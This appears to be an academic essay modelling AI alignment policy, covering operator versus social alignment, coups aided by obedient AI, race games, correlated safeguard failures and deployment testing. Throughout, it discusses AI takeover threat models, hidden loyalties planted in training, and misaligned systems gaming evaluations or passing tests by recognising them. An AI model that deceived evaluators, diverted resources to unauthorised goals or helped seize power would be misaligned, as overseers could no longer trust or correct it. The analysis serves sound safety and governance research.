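Closer supervision or a change in who gives the instructions can change what an AI does without changing the AI. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish "direct alignment", their term for operator alignment, from social alignment.

In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network for as long as possible, and it makes its users more politically polarised. The example has two versions, and the system does the same thing in both. In the first, Mark is dismayed because he never wanted that, which illustrates a failure of direct alignment, since he gave the system too narrow a goal. In the second, he finds out and carries on, which illustrates a failure of social alignment. Telling Mark about the polarisation would help in the first version, but in the second somebody would have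 to make him stop.

An alignment parameter is ambiguous about whom the AI is aligned to. If it rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the AI may have become better at doing what its operator wants, or better at respecting people its operator would ignore. LaCroix points out that a system can perform almost perfectly and still be misaligned because it serves one group at the expense of others. The two kinds of alignment coincide if the operator is a perfect altruist who knows what society wants, but Korinek and Balwit warn that an altruist who is wrong about what society wants becomes a dictator.

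Social alignment is also harder to put on a scale because people disagree. A majority may prefer A to B, another majority B to C, and a third C to A, which leaves society with no consistent ranking. Korinek and Balwit therefore ask only that a system never contradict the choices that people broadly agree on. A social alignment score of 0.7 could mean that the system contradicts 30% of those choices, or that it contradicts none of them but people agree on only 70% of the choices it faces.

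Whether an AI is socially aligned also depends on the size of the group. Two companies' AI systems may take customers from each other and still be socially aligned, since most countries allow competition. An AI can also respect everyone in its own country while helping that country dominate another. Larger groups agree on less, and Korinek and Balwit give fairly minimal examples of near-universal agreement, such as avoiding human extinction and keeping people involved in the gravest decisions made by autonomous weapons.

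### How obedience could help a coup

People who seize power illegally have always needed help from others, who could refuse. Suppose a mayor wants to divert city money to political allies and needs five clerks to process the payments. If each clerk has an even chance of refusing, the chance that all five comply is 3 per cent. If Ledger has replaced the clerks and obeys 95 per cent of the mayor's instructions, the mayor's chance of success rises to 95 per cent, so the obedience that makes the city safer from Ledger also makes it less safe from the mayor.

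The same thing could happen to a country. A head of government, or of an AI company, could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. Someone with access to training could give a system a hidden loyalty and let the army or the civil service adopt it. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons. Hidden loyalty is especially hard to represent with a single score, because the system might pass every test of obedience to the army while its real principal hasn't yet asked it for anything.

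In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) compare the danger of misuse with the danger of an AI takeover. They argue that a misaligned AI with superhuman abilities might disempower humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal, while an aligned AI with the same abilities would give its operators more power than anyone can be trusted with. Operators can't use an AI that ignores them to establish a dictatorship, so deliberate misuse on that scale requires the AI to be fairly well aligned to them.

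A rough calculation shows how the balance shifts. Let a be the chance that the most powerful AI obeys its operator, t the chance that a disobedient one takes over, and h the chance that whoever commands an obedient one uses it to seize power. The chance that somebody or something seizes power is

(1 − a)t + ah.

With t at 50 per cent and h at 10 per cent (both invented), raising a from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces this total from 30 to 14 per cent, so alignment research is worth having. But while the chance of an AI takeover falls from 25 to 5 per cent, the chance of a human takeover rises from 5 to 9 per cent. When a is 0.5, halving t would cut the total by 12.5 percentage points, and halving h would cut it by 2.5. When a is 0.9, halving t would cut it by 2.5 points, and halving h would cut it by 4.5. A government that watched only the total could miss when it should start spending on checks against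 its own officials.

The total also treats a human dictatorship and an AI takeover as equally bad, which many people would dispute. And if misaligned AI turns out to be less dangerous than many people fear, h could be greater than t, in which case better operator alignment would increase the total. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider the objection that an AI would gain little from extreme power, because more specialised ways of pursuing its goal usually work better. They reply that a sufficiently capable AI could seek power and use those specialised methods too, and that disempowering people might take it very little effort. They take the argument for AI takeover seriously but don't regard it as established.

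Coups and AI takeovers can also make each other more likely. A plotter who relies on AI to seize power has to put it in charge of things that people used to check, and can't easily have people monitor it, because they might stop the coup. If the AI is secretly misaligned, the plotter has removed the main obstacles to an AI takeover. Checks on officials therefore reduce both risks, while making AI more obedient reduces the risk of a takeover but increases the risk of a coup.

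### What might restrain the operator

Operator alignment is less dangerous if something else stops operators from doing harm, as the law often does. Korinek and Balwit describe an arrangement where society sets rules for operators, operators control their AI systems, and the systems behave acceptably as a result. This works only if the operator obeys the rules and the AI obeys the operator. In a successful coup, the operator has by definition broken the rules, and the plotters may be the people who enforce the law.

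Old laws may also have gaps that nobody noticed. Korinek and Balwit give the example of mass surveillance. It used to need so many workers that governments watched only important targets, so legal limits would have been redundant. Now AI can do the work cheaply, and the limits are necessary. Similarly, few countries have had a reason to write laws about who may command a million obedient officials.

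They therefore recommend imposing some norms directly on AI systems. For example, an AI could refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. Regulators might find this easier to check than the loyalty of soldiers, just as Korinek and Balwit think bias is easier to find in a lending algorithm than in the decisions of individual loan officers. If alignment were measured as obedience, such a refusal would count as misalignment and might lower the model's score, even though training the model to refuse had made the public safer.

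The plotters might still overcome the AI's refusal. They might trick it, and robustness against tricks was the weakest category for most of the models Petrova and Burden tested. They might also retrain it or rewrite its standing instructions, as players fought to do in one of the wargames described earlier. An AI that resisted retraining would be harder to misuse, but also harder to correct if its idea of a legitimate government were wrong. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some kinds of alignment could in principle avoid increasing the risk of misuse, but that many current techniques probably do increase it. They put more hope in robustness, in methods for controlling AI systems from outside, and especially in good governance.

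Competition might help as well. An operator with a monopoly on obedient, superhuman AI has far more power than one of ten operators with similar systems. But each of the ten could attempt a coup. Splitting an industry among more developers also shifts its resources toward speed, according to work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues described in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). A government that broke up an AI monopoly to prevent a coup could therefore increase the risk of an accident.

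Countries restrain one another too, unless one of them gets too far ahead. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could replace the present system, in which no state rules the others, with a hierarchy under its control. If the superintelligence escaped control, it could lead that hierarchy instead. They also report doubts that such a lead is possible. The political scientist James Fearon argues that rivals could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other analysts think espionage would soon erase any lead.

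Market prices can restrain the AI itself. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents value the firm's profit but also an unauthorised task, such as passing evaluations without solving the real problem. If agents everywhere divert computing power to that task, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful AI work then earns more profit, so the agents have a reason to return to it.

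The restraint weakens if diversion also makes a shared disaster more likely. Suppose a disaster would destroy half of everyone's income, and extra diversion raises its probability from 10 to 40 per cent. The share of income that firms expect to keep then falls from 95 to 80 per cent, which makes useful work about 16 per cent less rewarding to an agent, while the reward for cheating on an evaluation stays the same. In Pinter's model this feedback can produce two stable outcomes, one with little diversion and one with a lot.

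In this model, the owner and everyone else want less diversion, although the owner ignores some of the harm to other firms. Operator and social alignment therefore mostly improve together, and one number could probably represent both. But Pinter's market forces would not stop an owner who wanted the AI to hurt somebody.

### One improvement in safety, three results

Changing whom the AI serves can reverse the conclusion drawn from even a very simple race game. In the game by Abraham and colleagues, racing dominates if (0.5 − x)(A − B) exceeds the shared cost c, and mutual restraint is stable if it is less than c.

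With x at 0.3 and payoffs of 10 for coming first (A) and 6 for coming second (B), racing for the prize is worth 0.8, so restraint is stable when c is 1. If alignment research then lowers c to 0.5, the outcome depends on what the researchers have achieved.

They may have made AI less accident-prone without changing who benefits from it. They may have made it serve only the country that owns it, so the loser gets 2 instead of 6. Or they may have made it respect both countries' interests, so the winner gets 9 and the loser 7. These payoffs are illustrative, not measured. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), also by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, includes a similar warning that its own payoffs should be used only for their order.

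| Whom the AI serves | A | B | c | Value of racing for the prize | Both hold back | Accelerate alone | Both accelerate | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the research | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0.8 | 8 | 7.8 | 7 | Restraint is stable |
| No change in who benefits | 10 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 8 | 8.3 | 7.5 | Racing dominates |
| Only the winner | 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 6 | 7.1 | 5.5 | Racing dominates |
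| Both countries | 9 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 | Restraint is stable |

If the AI serves only the winner, a country gains 1.1 by breaking a mutual agreement to hold back. An agreement that relied on trust would not be worth negotiating, even with perfect inspections, unless it also included a penalty greater than 1.1 or a way to share the prize. If the AI serves both countries, a country loses 0.1 by breaking the agreement. Inspections are then worth paying for, because each country needs only to know that the other is holding back. The fall in c is the same in both cases, so a government could not decide which policy to choose using a model that recorded alignment progress only as a fall in c.

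Better obedience can even leave both countries worse off. Before the research, they could hold back and get 8 each, or 7 each if they failed to trust one another. With an AI that serves only the winner, they race and get 5.5 each. Most of this loss comes from the lower payoff for second place. If the winner gained what the loser lost, with A at 12 and B at 4, the countries would still race but would get 7.5 each, less than the 8 they got by holding back.

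The risk of disaster can therefore fall while the race becomes harder to stop. This can happen outside the RAND game too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a shared hazard. The firms can sustain perpetual racing when the risk is low but not when it is high.

Social alignment helps only if it includes people outside the winning country. An AI that respected every citizen of that country and nobody else would leave the loser with 2. Even Korinek and Balwit's version of alignment with the whole world might not be enough, because it covers only what nearly everyone agrees on. It would lower c, since people agree that AI shouldn't cause extinction, but A − B could stay the same because they don't agree on how to divide the benefits of AGI.

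### Is the winner's advantage enough?

A designer of race games could fairly object that these models already include most of this under other names. In the RAND game, A − B measures how much better it is to come first, which depends partly on whether the winner's AI cares about the loser. Roussel and colleagues use W, the winner's advantage, which covers hostility between states and any benefits that reach the loser. Armstrong and colleagues use e for the enmity between teams.

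Adding another variable for the AI's loyalties could then count the same thing twice. Many other things affect the winner's advantage, such as how quickly the loser can copy the technology and whether the winner has promised to share its profits. A country deciding whether to race needs to know how much it would lose by coming second, but it doesn't need to divide that loss between the AI's goals and the rival's government. *Against racing to AGI* argues that people may overestimate the benefits of racing, and a modeler can represent this by lowering A − B.

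The objection succeeds when the decision doesn't change whom the AI serves. An analyst who wants to know whether inspections would stabilise a truce this year can estimate A − B, leave it fixed, and ask how much each country trusts the other. In the RAND game, one ratio is enough to answer this question. With x at 0.3, restraint is stable whenever (A − B)/c is less than 5. The ratio is 4 before the research in the table. After the research, it is 16 if the AI serves only the winner and 4 if it serves both countries. The ratio is one number, but it isn't an alignment parameter, because it depends as much on the prize as on the danger.

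The objection fails when alignment progress is the thing a government is deciding about. Nobody can use an AI to win a war or dominate a market if it won't do as it's told, so the winner's advantage depends on operator alignment. Let π be the probability that the AI obeys its owner. Suppose an obedient AI is worth 8 more to the winner than to the loser, and a disobedient one costs each country 2. Then

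A − B = 8π and c = 2(1 − π).

At a π of 0.5, the gap is 4 and c is 1, as before the research. At 0.75, c has halved to 0.5, but the gap has grown to 6, so racing for the prize is worth 1.2. Restraint would break down when π passed about 0.56, but an analyst who left the gap at 4 would expect it to hold until 0.6.

The winner could prevent this by sharing the extra value with its rival. To keep restraint stable, it would have to give up a little over 29 per cent at a π of 0.75 and about 43 per cent at 0.9 (50 per cent would be an equal split). Countries might therefore benefit from agreeing on how to share the benefits while the AI is still unreliable, when a smaller concession is enough. But a race also does less damage as AI becomes more reliable. At 0.9, each country loses only 0.2, compared with 1 at the start.

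Whom the AI serves also affects enmity between developers, so the same technical progress can increase the risk of disaster or eliminate it. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, μ is the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe, and e is enmity, or how bad a team considers losing to a rival relative to a disaster. Progress in alignment should raise μ. Two teams that know nobody's capability choose a safety level of μ/(2e), up to a maximum of 1. With μ and e both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If μ rises to 0.75 and e stays the same, the chance falls to 25 per cent. But if the new methods make each team's AI serve that team so faithfully that losing to a rival becomes as bad as a disaster, e rises to 1 and the chance of disaster rises to 62.5 per cent. If they instead make the AI considerate enough of others to reduce e to 0.25,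 both teams choose full safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

Leaving the winner's advantage (W) fixed can make a model too pessimistic or too optimistic about whether states will race. In the RAND example, it predicts a race even if the AI serves both countries. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, it can predict a stable pause when there would be none. Suppose two equally advanced states face a 15 per cent risk from racing, with W at 0.7, σ (technological uncertainty) at 0.1 and the cost of losing control at 2. A mutual pause is stable because that cost is above the threshold of 0.81. If alignment research cuts the risk to 5 per cent and W stays at 0.7, the threshold rises to 1.75 and the pause is still stable. But if the AI now serves only the winner and W rises to 1, the threshold is 2.93 and the pause is no longer stable.

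The problem remains if the analyst varies both quantities independently. Suppose c is equally likely to be 1 or 0.5, and the gap in the RAND game is equally likely to be 2 or 4. Racing dominates only when c is 0.5 and the gap is 4.

- If the two are independent, that happens 25 per cent of the time.
- If successful research always comes with the larger gap, because it makes AI more obedient to its owner, it happens 50 per cent of the time.
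- If successful research always comes with the smaller gap, because it makes AI considerate of both countries, it never happens.

Each quantity has the same range and the same average in all three cases. A careful sensitivity analysis that treated the quantities as unrelated would give 25 per cent, which is wrong for both kinds of alignment research. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among their game's limits and say that strategies could change if a higher reward came with a higher or lower risk.

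The cost c has a similar problem because it also includes misuse. If obedience reduced the danger from misaligned AI by 0.6 and increased the danger from misuse by 0.1, c would fall from 1 to 0.5. An estimate that counted only misalignment would put c at 0.4.

These games treat each country as a single player with a single payoff, so no value of A − B, W or e can represent a coup inside the winning country. Suppose A is 10 for the government. It is also 10 for the citizens, unless the government uses the AI to seize absolute power, which would leave them with 2. If the chance of that is 10 per cent, winning is worth an expected 9.2 to the citizens. With B at 6 and c at 0.7, racing for the prize is worth 0.8 to the government and 0.64 to the citizens. The government would race whatever its rival did, but its citizens would want it to hold back if the rival held back.

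## Which modelling choices change the advice

Changing whom an AI serves can reverse a model's advice. So can changing assumptions unrelated to loyalty, such as whether the danger depends on how far AI is ahead of safety work, whether safeguards and systems fail for the same reasons, and how much anyone can learn about a system before relying on it.

### How far AI has outrun safety

In the RAND game, the shared cost c is the same however far AI has advanced beyond what people know how to make safe. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes the danger depend on that distance. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), which they can change at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a constant speed slower than racing. There is no risk while the more capable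 firm's AI is below the threshold. Above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk can jump at the threshold and can rise with the distance above it.

Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Suppose that a year of racing raises a firm's profit by about 22 per cent and lowers its rival's by about 10 per cent, that firms discount future profit at 15 per cent a year, and that safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. Suppose also that the hazard is 8 per cent a year anywhere above the threshold. (All these figures are illustrative.) Two tied firms above the threshold can race for ever, which is worth 7.7 times their current annual profit. Or they can pause until safety catches up and then advance in step with it. If the pause lasts T years, that plan is worth

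4.35 + 5.65 × e^(−0.23T).

Pausing until safety catches up is worth 10 if there is no wait and 4.35 if the wait is endless. A one-year pause is worth 8.8, so the firms do better by pausing, but a four-year pause is worth 6.6, so they do better by racing. Pausing and racing are equally good when safety is about 2.3 years from catching up.

Tied firms therefore pause when they are slightly above the threshold and race when they are far above it, because the AI they have already built remains dangerous during a pause. A short pause soon makes them safe, but a long one means giving up years of growth while still facing the hazard for most of that time. The pattern appears in the example even though the hazard is 8 per cent at every distance above the threshold.

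Fudenberg and Koh found that countries hold back when AI is slightly ahead of safety and race when it is far ahead. The RAND game can't produce this pattern with a fixed cost of failure, c. Two countries that hold back avoid c altogether, so whether restraint is stable doesn't depend on how far ahead AI is. Letting c rise with the distance would reverse the pattern. A larger c favours restraint, so the countries would race when AI is slightly ahead and hold back when it is far ahead.

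A government that assumed a fixed cost might wait until the danger looked serious before asking the firms to pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it should ask early, because the firms would refuse if safety needed four years to catch up. The government could still change their minds by speeding up safety work. If safety advanced at 0.8 of racing speed instead of 0.5, the four-year wait would shrink to two and a half years, and pausing would be worth 9.9. The government might also have good reason to force a pause, since these firms count only their own lost profits and a disaster would do far more harm to everyone else.

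Other kinds of alignment progress can start a race. Suppose the firms are tied at the threshold, where advancing in step with safety is worth 10. If research halves the hazard above the threshold to 4 per cent, racing is worth 11.1. Either firm can secure at least that much whatever its rival does, so joint restraint can't last. If both race, the annual risk rises from zero to 4 per cent, which compounds to about one in three over a decade. Faster safety work and a lower hazard would both improve an alignment parameter, but only faster safety work makes restraint easier to sustain.

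Even a high hazard doesn't guarantee restraint. With these figures, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable when the hazard is between 5 and 10 per cent, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Above 10 per cent, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a firm at the threshold gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't. The firms in the model know exactly where the threshold is. Real firms would probably disagree about where it is, and the more optimistic one would see less reason to stop.

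### Safeguards that fail together

Developers often hope that several imperfect safeguards will together make a reliable one, an approach known as *defence in depth*. Three safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail together 0.1 per cent of the time if their failures were independent. Now suppose that half of each safeguard's failures come from one common cause, such as an AI that has learned to deceive its overseers. The common cause defeats all three 5 per cent of the time. When it is absent, each safeguard still has about a 5.3 per cent chance of failing by itself, so the chance that all three fail is

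0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501.

That is 50 times the figure for independent safeguards, although each safeguard is as reliable as before. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, points out that even a small common cause can account for most of the risk when independent failures are rare.

The common cause changes which safeguard a developer should choose. Adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind would reduce the risk from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent if failures were independent, but would leave it at 5 per cent with the common cause. Replacing one of the three with a cruder safeguard that fails 30 per cent of the time, for unrelated reasons, would triple the risk to 0.3 per cent if all failures were independent. With the common cause, it would cut the risk from 5 to 1.6 per cent.

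Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine how far real alignment techniques share their weaknesses. If ten techniques each failed 10 per cent of the time, they note, the chance of all ten failing would be one in ten billion if they were independent and 10 per cent if they were perfectly correlated. They then compare seven techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the cheapest techniques are training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger system. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

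- sudden or extreme gains in capability;
- deception that emerges early in training;
- emergent misalignment;
- tasks where checking an answer is about as hard as producing it;
- good behaviour that doesn't carry over to new situations.

Dung and Mai conclude that developers should proceed more cautiously if their safeguards fail under the same conditions. They also think researchers should often prefer a technique with unrelated failures to a more reliable one that fails when the others do. One promising pair is debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, in which researchers find and adjust a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Together, they cover every condition except poor generalization, though nobody has shown that they work together in a leading system.

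Dung and Mai reached these judgements by argument, not experiment, and they call the analysis exploratory. Two techniques with the same weakness might still fail on different occasions, so a modeller can't use Dung and Mai's table to estimate what share of failures the techniques have in common.

Some experimental evidence suggests that AI systems make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which coding agents wrote 48 versions of one program, using 23 models and three programming languages. Many of the versions failed in the same way. The paper also cites evidence that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. This is a reason to doubt forecasts that better AI monitors will make AI safer. If three monitors each fail 10 per cent of the time and all three share half of those failures,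 they all fail together 5 per cent of the time. If better monitors each fail only 6 per cent of the time but share all of their failures, they all fail together 6 per cent of the time.

### Ten systems that are each 90 per cent likely to be aligned

Suppose a government can license either one advanced AI system or ten, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being aligned. Licensing one brings a 10 per cent chance of disaster. The chance with ten depends on how misalignment arises and on what it takes to cause or prevent a disaster.

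| Source of misalignment | One misaligned system is enough for disaster | One aligned system is enough for defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent in each system | 65% | One in ten billion |
| Half from a common cause | 45% | 5% |
| Entirely from a common cause | 10% | 10% |

An alignment parameter of 0.9 is consistent with every cell of the table, but the advice differs between cells. The government should license one system if one misaligned system is enough for disaster, and ten if one aligned system can defend everybody. The number of licences makes no difference if misalignment comes entirely from a common cause. Making developers use different training methods increases the risk in the first case and reduces it in the second, so the government would also need to know which case applies before deciding whether to require this.

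*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures that conflict becomes unavoidable if even one of several AIs has nothing to lose by trying to seize power. *"Redundant" AI alignment* explores the opposite hope, that people could create many AIs to represent different people, so that the others could shut down any that got out of control. Whether aligned AIs could contain a misaligned one may depend on the threat. Nine aligned AIs might stop a tenth from emptying bank accounts, but they could do less about a pathogen it had already released.

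Systems can also fail together without sharing a fault. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano argues that misaligned systems may in effect coordinate, so that many turn on people at once. If the misaligned systems acted together and the aligned ones didn't, counting how many there are of each would understate the danger.

### One dominant AI or many

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether people would be safer with one dominant superintelligence or with many. They imagine that each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. A single dominant AI would then have a 10 per cent chance of being on humanity's side. With a large population, about a tenth of the AIs would be on humanity's side, and people might survive by joining coalitions, as small states do. The two philosophers tentatively prefer many AIs, but accept that a single AI could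 be safer if many would fight long wars in which people were civilian casualties.

Their argument assumes that each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. *Sufficiently many Godzillas as an alignment strategy*, a forum discussion, includes the objection that the 10 per cent chance of an AI being aligned may only express our ignorance about whether alignment happens by default. In that case, either all the AIs will be aligned or none will, so a thousand AIs would give us the same 10 per cent chance of getting an aligned one as a single AI would.

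Even with independence, the 10 per cent figure alone doesn't determine which policy is better, because that also depends on how many aligned AIs people need. If 5 per cent of a thousand AIs is enough to protect humanity, independent draws will almost always produce that many. If people need 20 per cent, independent draws will almost never produce enough, and humanity would be better off betting on one AI.

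Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also work out when one AI would come to dominate. The first AI can attack as soon as it has prepared, and the second is safe once it has built a defence. One AI dominates if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind the first. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3, and the lag is 15 days, the second AI is safe after 18 days and both survive. If an attack takes 6 days and the lag is 60, the first AI wins easily. The time an AI needs to reach full strength cancels out, provided it is the same for both.

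All their policy recommendations aim to make many AIs more likely. They say that a reader who thinks one AI would be safer can reverse the recommendations. For example, a government that wanted a single AI would try to lengthen the lag instead of shortening it. But if the AIs are bound to be either all aligned or all misaligned, changing the lag may achieve little.

### One level of misalignment, three outcomes

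A shared danger can also make it impossible to predict an AI's behaviour from its goals. Pinter's market model represents misalignment as a single number, the weight that AI agents give to an unauthorised task. In one example, with a weight of 0.023, agents might divert about 3, 35 or 87 per cent of computing capacity to that task. The corresponding chances of a common disaster are roughly 14, 83 and 99 per cent.

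Each outcome sustains itself because the diversion agents expect determines how likely they think a disaster is, and therefore how much useful work seems worth doing. When Pinter holds the chance of disaster fixed, only one outcome remains. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the agents' behaviour affects the danger and what they expect of one another, as well as how misaligned they are.

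Small improvements in alignment may do little once diversion is high. In Pinter's example, the high-diversion outcome disappears only when the weight falls by 27 per cent, to about 0.0167. The low-diversion outcome disappears after a smaller change, a rise of about 18 per cent.

The number of industries in the model can also reverse the policy advice. With one industry, a small coordinated cut in AI capacity usually makes people better off, because firms ignore how their investment affects wages and the shared danger. Pinter's two-industry version includes an example in which people gain when one industry expands. If AI produces more consumer devices, for instance, software becomes scarcer and its price rises, which draws the software industry's AI back to useful work. A small charge on AI capacity then helps in the software industry but does harm in the device industry. Expanding the device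 industry still helped in 25 of 27 variations of the example.

Putting many firms' AI under one controller has no clear effect either. The controller has more reason to avoid a disaster that would hurt all its clients. But it also takes into account that diversion reduces demand for workers and so lowers its clients' wage bill, which makes diversion more attractive.

Pinter's three-outcome example uses extreme values, including a disaster that destroys 99 per cent of income. To get more plausible values, Pinter asked four AI models for estimates. Each of the twelve sets of central estimates gave a single outcome, with diversion between about 1 and 7 per cent. The feedback from common danger added at most 0.13 percentage points. The estimates are language models' guesses, but a modeller who accepted them could leave the feedback out.

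### A test that a misaligned system can pass

Many models let a decision-maker act on an alignment parameter without specifying how anyone would find out its value. Suppose a developer believes that the system it plans to build has an 80 per cent chance of being aligned. Deploying an aligned system gains 1, and deploying a misaligned one loses 9. If the developer will learn the truth before deciding, it will deploy only an aligned system, so its expected gain is 0.8.

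The second developer will see only the result of a test, which 95 per cent of aligned systems and 60 per cent of misaligned ones pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a system is aligned if it passes is

(0.8 × 0.95) ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.76 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 86 per cent.

The expected gain from deployment equals the expected loss at 90 per cent, so deployment is worthwhile only above that level. The second developer should therefore not deploy even after a pass, which makes the system worth nothing to it. If building the system costs 0.3, only the first developer should build it.

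A better test can reverse the second decision, even if the system's alignment is unchanged. If only 20 per cent of misaligned systems pass, a pass raises the chance of alignment to 95 per cent. The system is then worth 0.40 before the cost of building it, so the second developer should build it.

A misaligned system may pass a test because it recognises that it is being tested, or because the test measures the wrong thing, as in the wargame described earlier. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* adds that an AI may behave well while people are in control but differently once they have handed control over, which it calls the King Lear problem.

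Repeating a test helps only if its mistakes are independent. Three independent passes would raise the chance of alignment to 94 per cent, enough to deploy. But if the misaligned systems that pass do so because they recognise the test, they will pass it every time, and the chance stays at about 85 per cent.

Testing can also change which developer should go ahead. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* imagines one firm with a 10 per cent chance of producing an aligned AI and another with a 4 per cent chance. After testing its system, the first firm would conclude more than half the time that its own chance was below 4 per cent, and would prefer the second firm to go ahead. How often this would happen depends on the test. The first firm's system would fail the weaker test above about 37 per cent of the time and the better one about 73 per cent of the time. Failing either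 test would reduce its chance of being aligned to about 1 per cent. A model that always favoured the firm with the better safety record would leave out this reason for the firms to cooperate.

Rivals may also be unable to observe each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can hide a new system until they deploy it, which lets one of them race unnoticed. With the illustrative figures used earlier, mutual restraint fails at a hazard below 5 per cent a year, however quickly firms reveal their progress. At 5.5 per cent, it breaks down if firms can hide their progress for more than about a year. At 8 per cent, it survives delays of up to about eight years, and above 10 per cent it can survive any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the firms, such as METR, could shorten the delay. A government would need to know the hazard before deciding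 whether to pay for such an evaluator.

### When a dimension is worth adding

A modeller should add another dimension of alignment only if plausible values of it change the recommended action. To check this, the modeller should list the available actions and choose a plausible range for the new quantity before running the model, then find the best action for values across that range. If the same action is best throughout, the quantity can be fixed at any value in the range. If the best action changes, the modeller should represent the quantity separately and try to learn more about it.

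For the second developer above, the new quantity might be the share of misaligned systems that pass the test. Deploying after a pass is worthwhile only if that share is below about 42 per cent. If experts put it between 50 and 80 per cent, the developer shouldn't deploy, whatever the exact figure. If they put it between 20 and 80 per cent, the exact figure could change the decision.

Changing one quantity at a time can miss a reversal in the advice. In the RAND example above, racing dominated only if c was low and the gap between first and second place was large, so a modeller who tested the two separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

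The result also depends on which actions are available, as it did with the controls for Ledger, so a modeller has to repeat the test whenever somebody proposes a new policy.

Reversing the advice sometimes gains too little to matter. Suppose the share of misaligned systems that pass is equally likely to be 40 or 60 per cent. A developer who used the average, 50 per cent, would not deploy. A developer who knew the share was 40 per cent would deploy, but would gain only 0.04. Since the share is 40 per cent only half the time, finding out the true figure is worth 0.02 on average. If the share were equally likely to be 20 or 80 per cent, the average would still be 50 per cent, but finding out would be worth 0.20.
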